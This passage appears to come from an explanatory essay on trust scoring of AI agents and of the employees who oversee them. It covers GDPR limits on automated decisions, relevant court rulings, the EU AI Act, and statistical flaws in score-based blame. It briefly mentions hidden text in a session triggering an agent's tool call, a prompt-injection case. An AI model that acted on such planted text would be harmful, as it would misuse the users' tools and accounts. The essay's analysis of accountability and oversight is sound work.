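KYA would score Dana as well as her agents. A restriction that would not harm Ledger could lose her a promotion or her job. Attributing each action also requires the employer to watch her more closely. The auditor knew that she clicked after 12 seconds only because the system timed her. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that national courts had failed to protect the privacy of a worker whose employer read his messages, partly because they had not established whether he knew in advance that this could happen.

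The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Employers may make them only in limited circumstances, and in most of these the person can demand human review and contest the result. An employer cannot avoid the restriction by having someone else produce the score. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender "draws strongly" on.

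A token reviewer does not solve the problem either. In 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers had been little more than symbolic. It also required Ola to tell drivers how it used their data in scores that included an estimate of how likely they were to commit fraud. A manager who confirmed Dana's restriction without looking at the evidence would be in the same position as Dana was when she approved the batch.

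To contest a score, a person needs to know how it was produced. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that produced an automated decision, and that providing a complex formula alone is not enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. For Dana, this could mean a list of the events that lowered her score, with the evidence for each event and what her score would be without that event. She could then contest a deduction for a tool call that hidden text had triggered in her session.

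The EU AI Act will classify AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, and employers will have to tell workers before using such systems. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program that subtracts 10 points after each leak may therefore fall outside the Act, even if the consequences for Dana are serious. The GDPR would still apply, because it covers personal data no matter what kind of software processes it.

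Busy employees, like busy orchestrators, collect more debits than less busy ones with the same error rate. Suppose Dana processes 2,000 payments a year and a colleague 250, and both make one mistake per 1,000 payments. Dana then has an 86 percent chance of at least one debit during the year, and her colleague 22 percent. An employer that ranks them by score would penalise Dana for processing more payments.

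### Why a low score is not a finding of fault

A finding of fault concerns one past action and what a party did, knew and could have prevented, whereas a trust score sums up many events. An agent can have a low score without being at fault, because of false alarms or exposure to attacks. A clean score does not rule out fault either, since Reader still had one when it accepted the fraudster's account number.

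A poor record can still be relevant evidence. Suppose Reader misreads one account number in 100 and another sub-agent misreads one in 200. If both processed the same number of invoices and an error could have come from either, the odds are two to one that Reader made it. An auditor who blamed Reader on that basis alone would be wrong a third of the time, even though a few minutes with the transcript might show which sub-agent made the error.

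Using the score to decide who was at fault can also turn a small chance difference in scores into a large one. Suppose Ledger and a second orchestrator are equally reliable and both start at 50, and an agent loses 10 points for each failure attributed to it. By chance, Ledger causes the first failure, and its score drops to 40. If the next four failures are unclear and the auditor blames each on the agent with the lower score, Ledger will fall to 0 while the other agent stays at 50, even if each caused about half of the five failures. The auditor can use scores to decide whose records to read first, but should base any deduction on evidence from the event itself.
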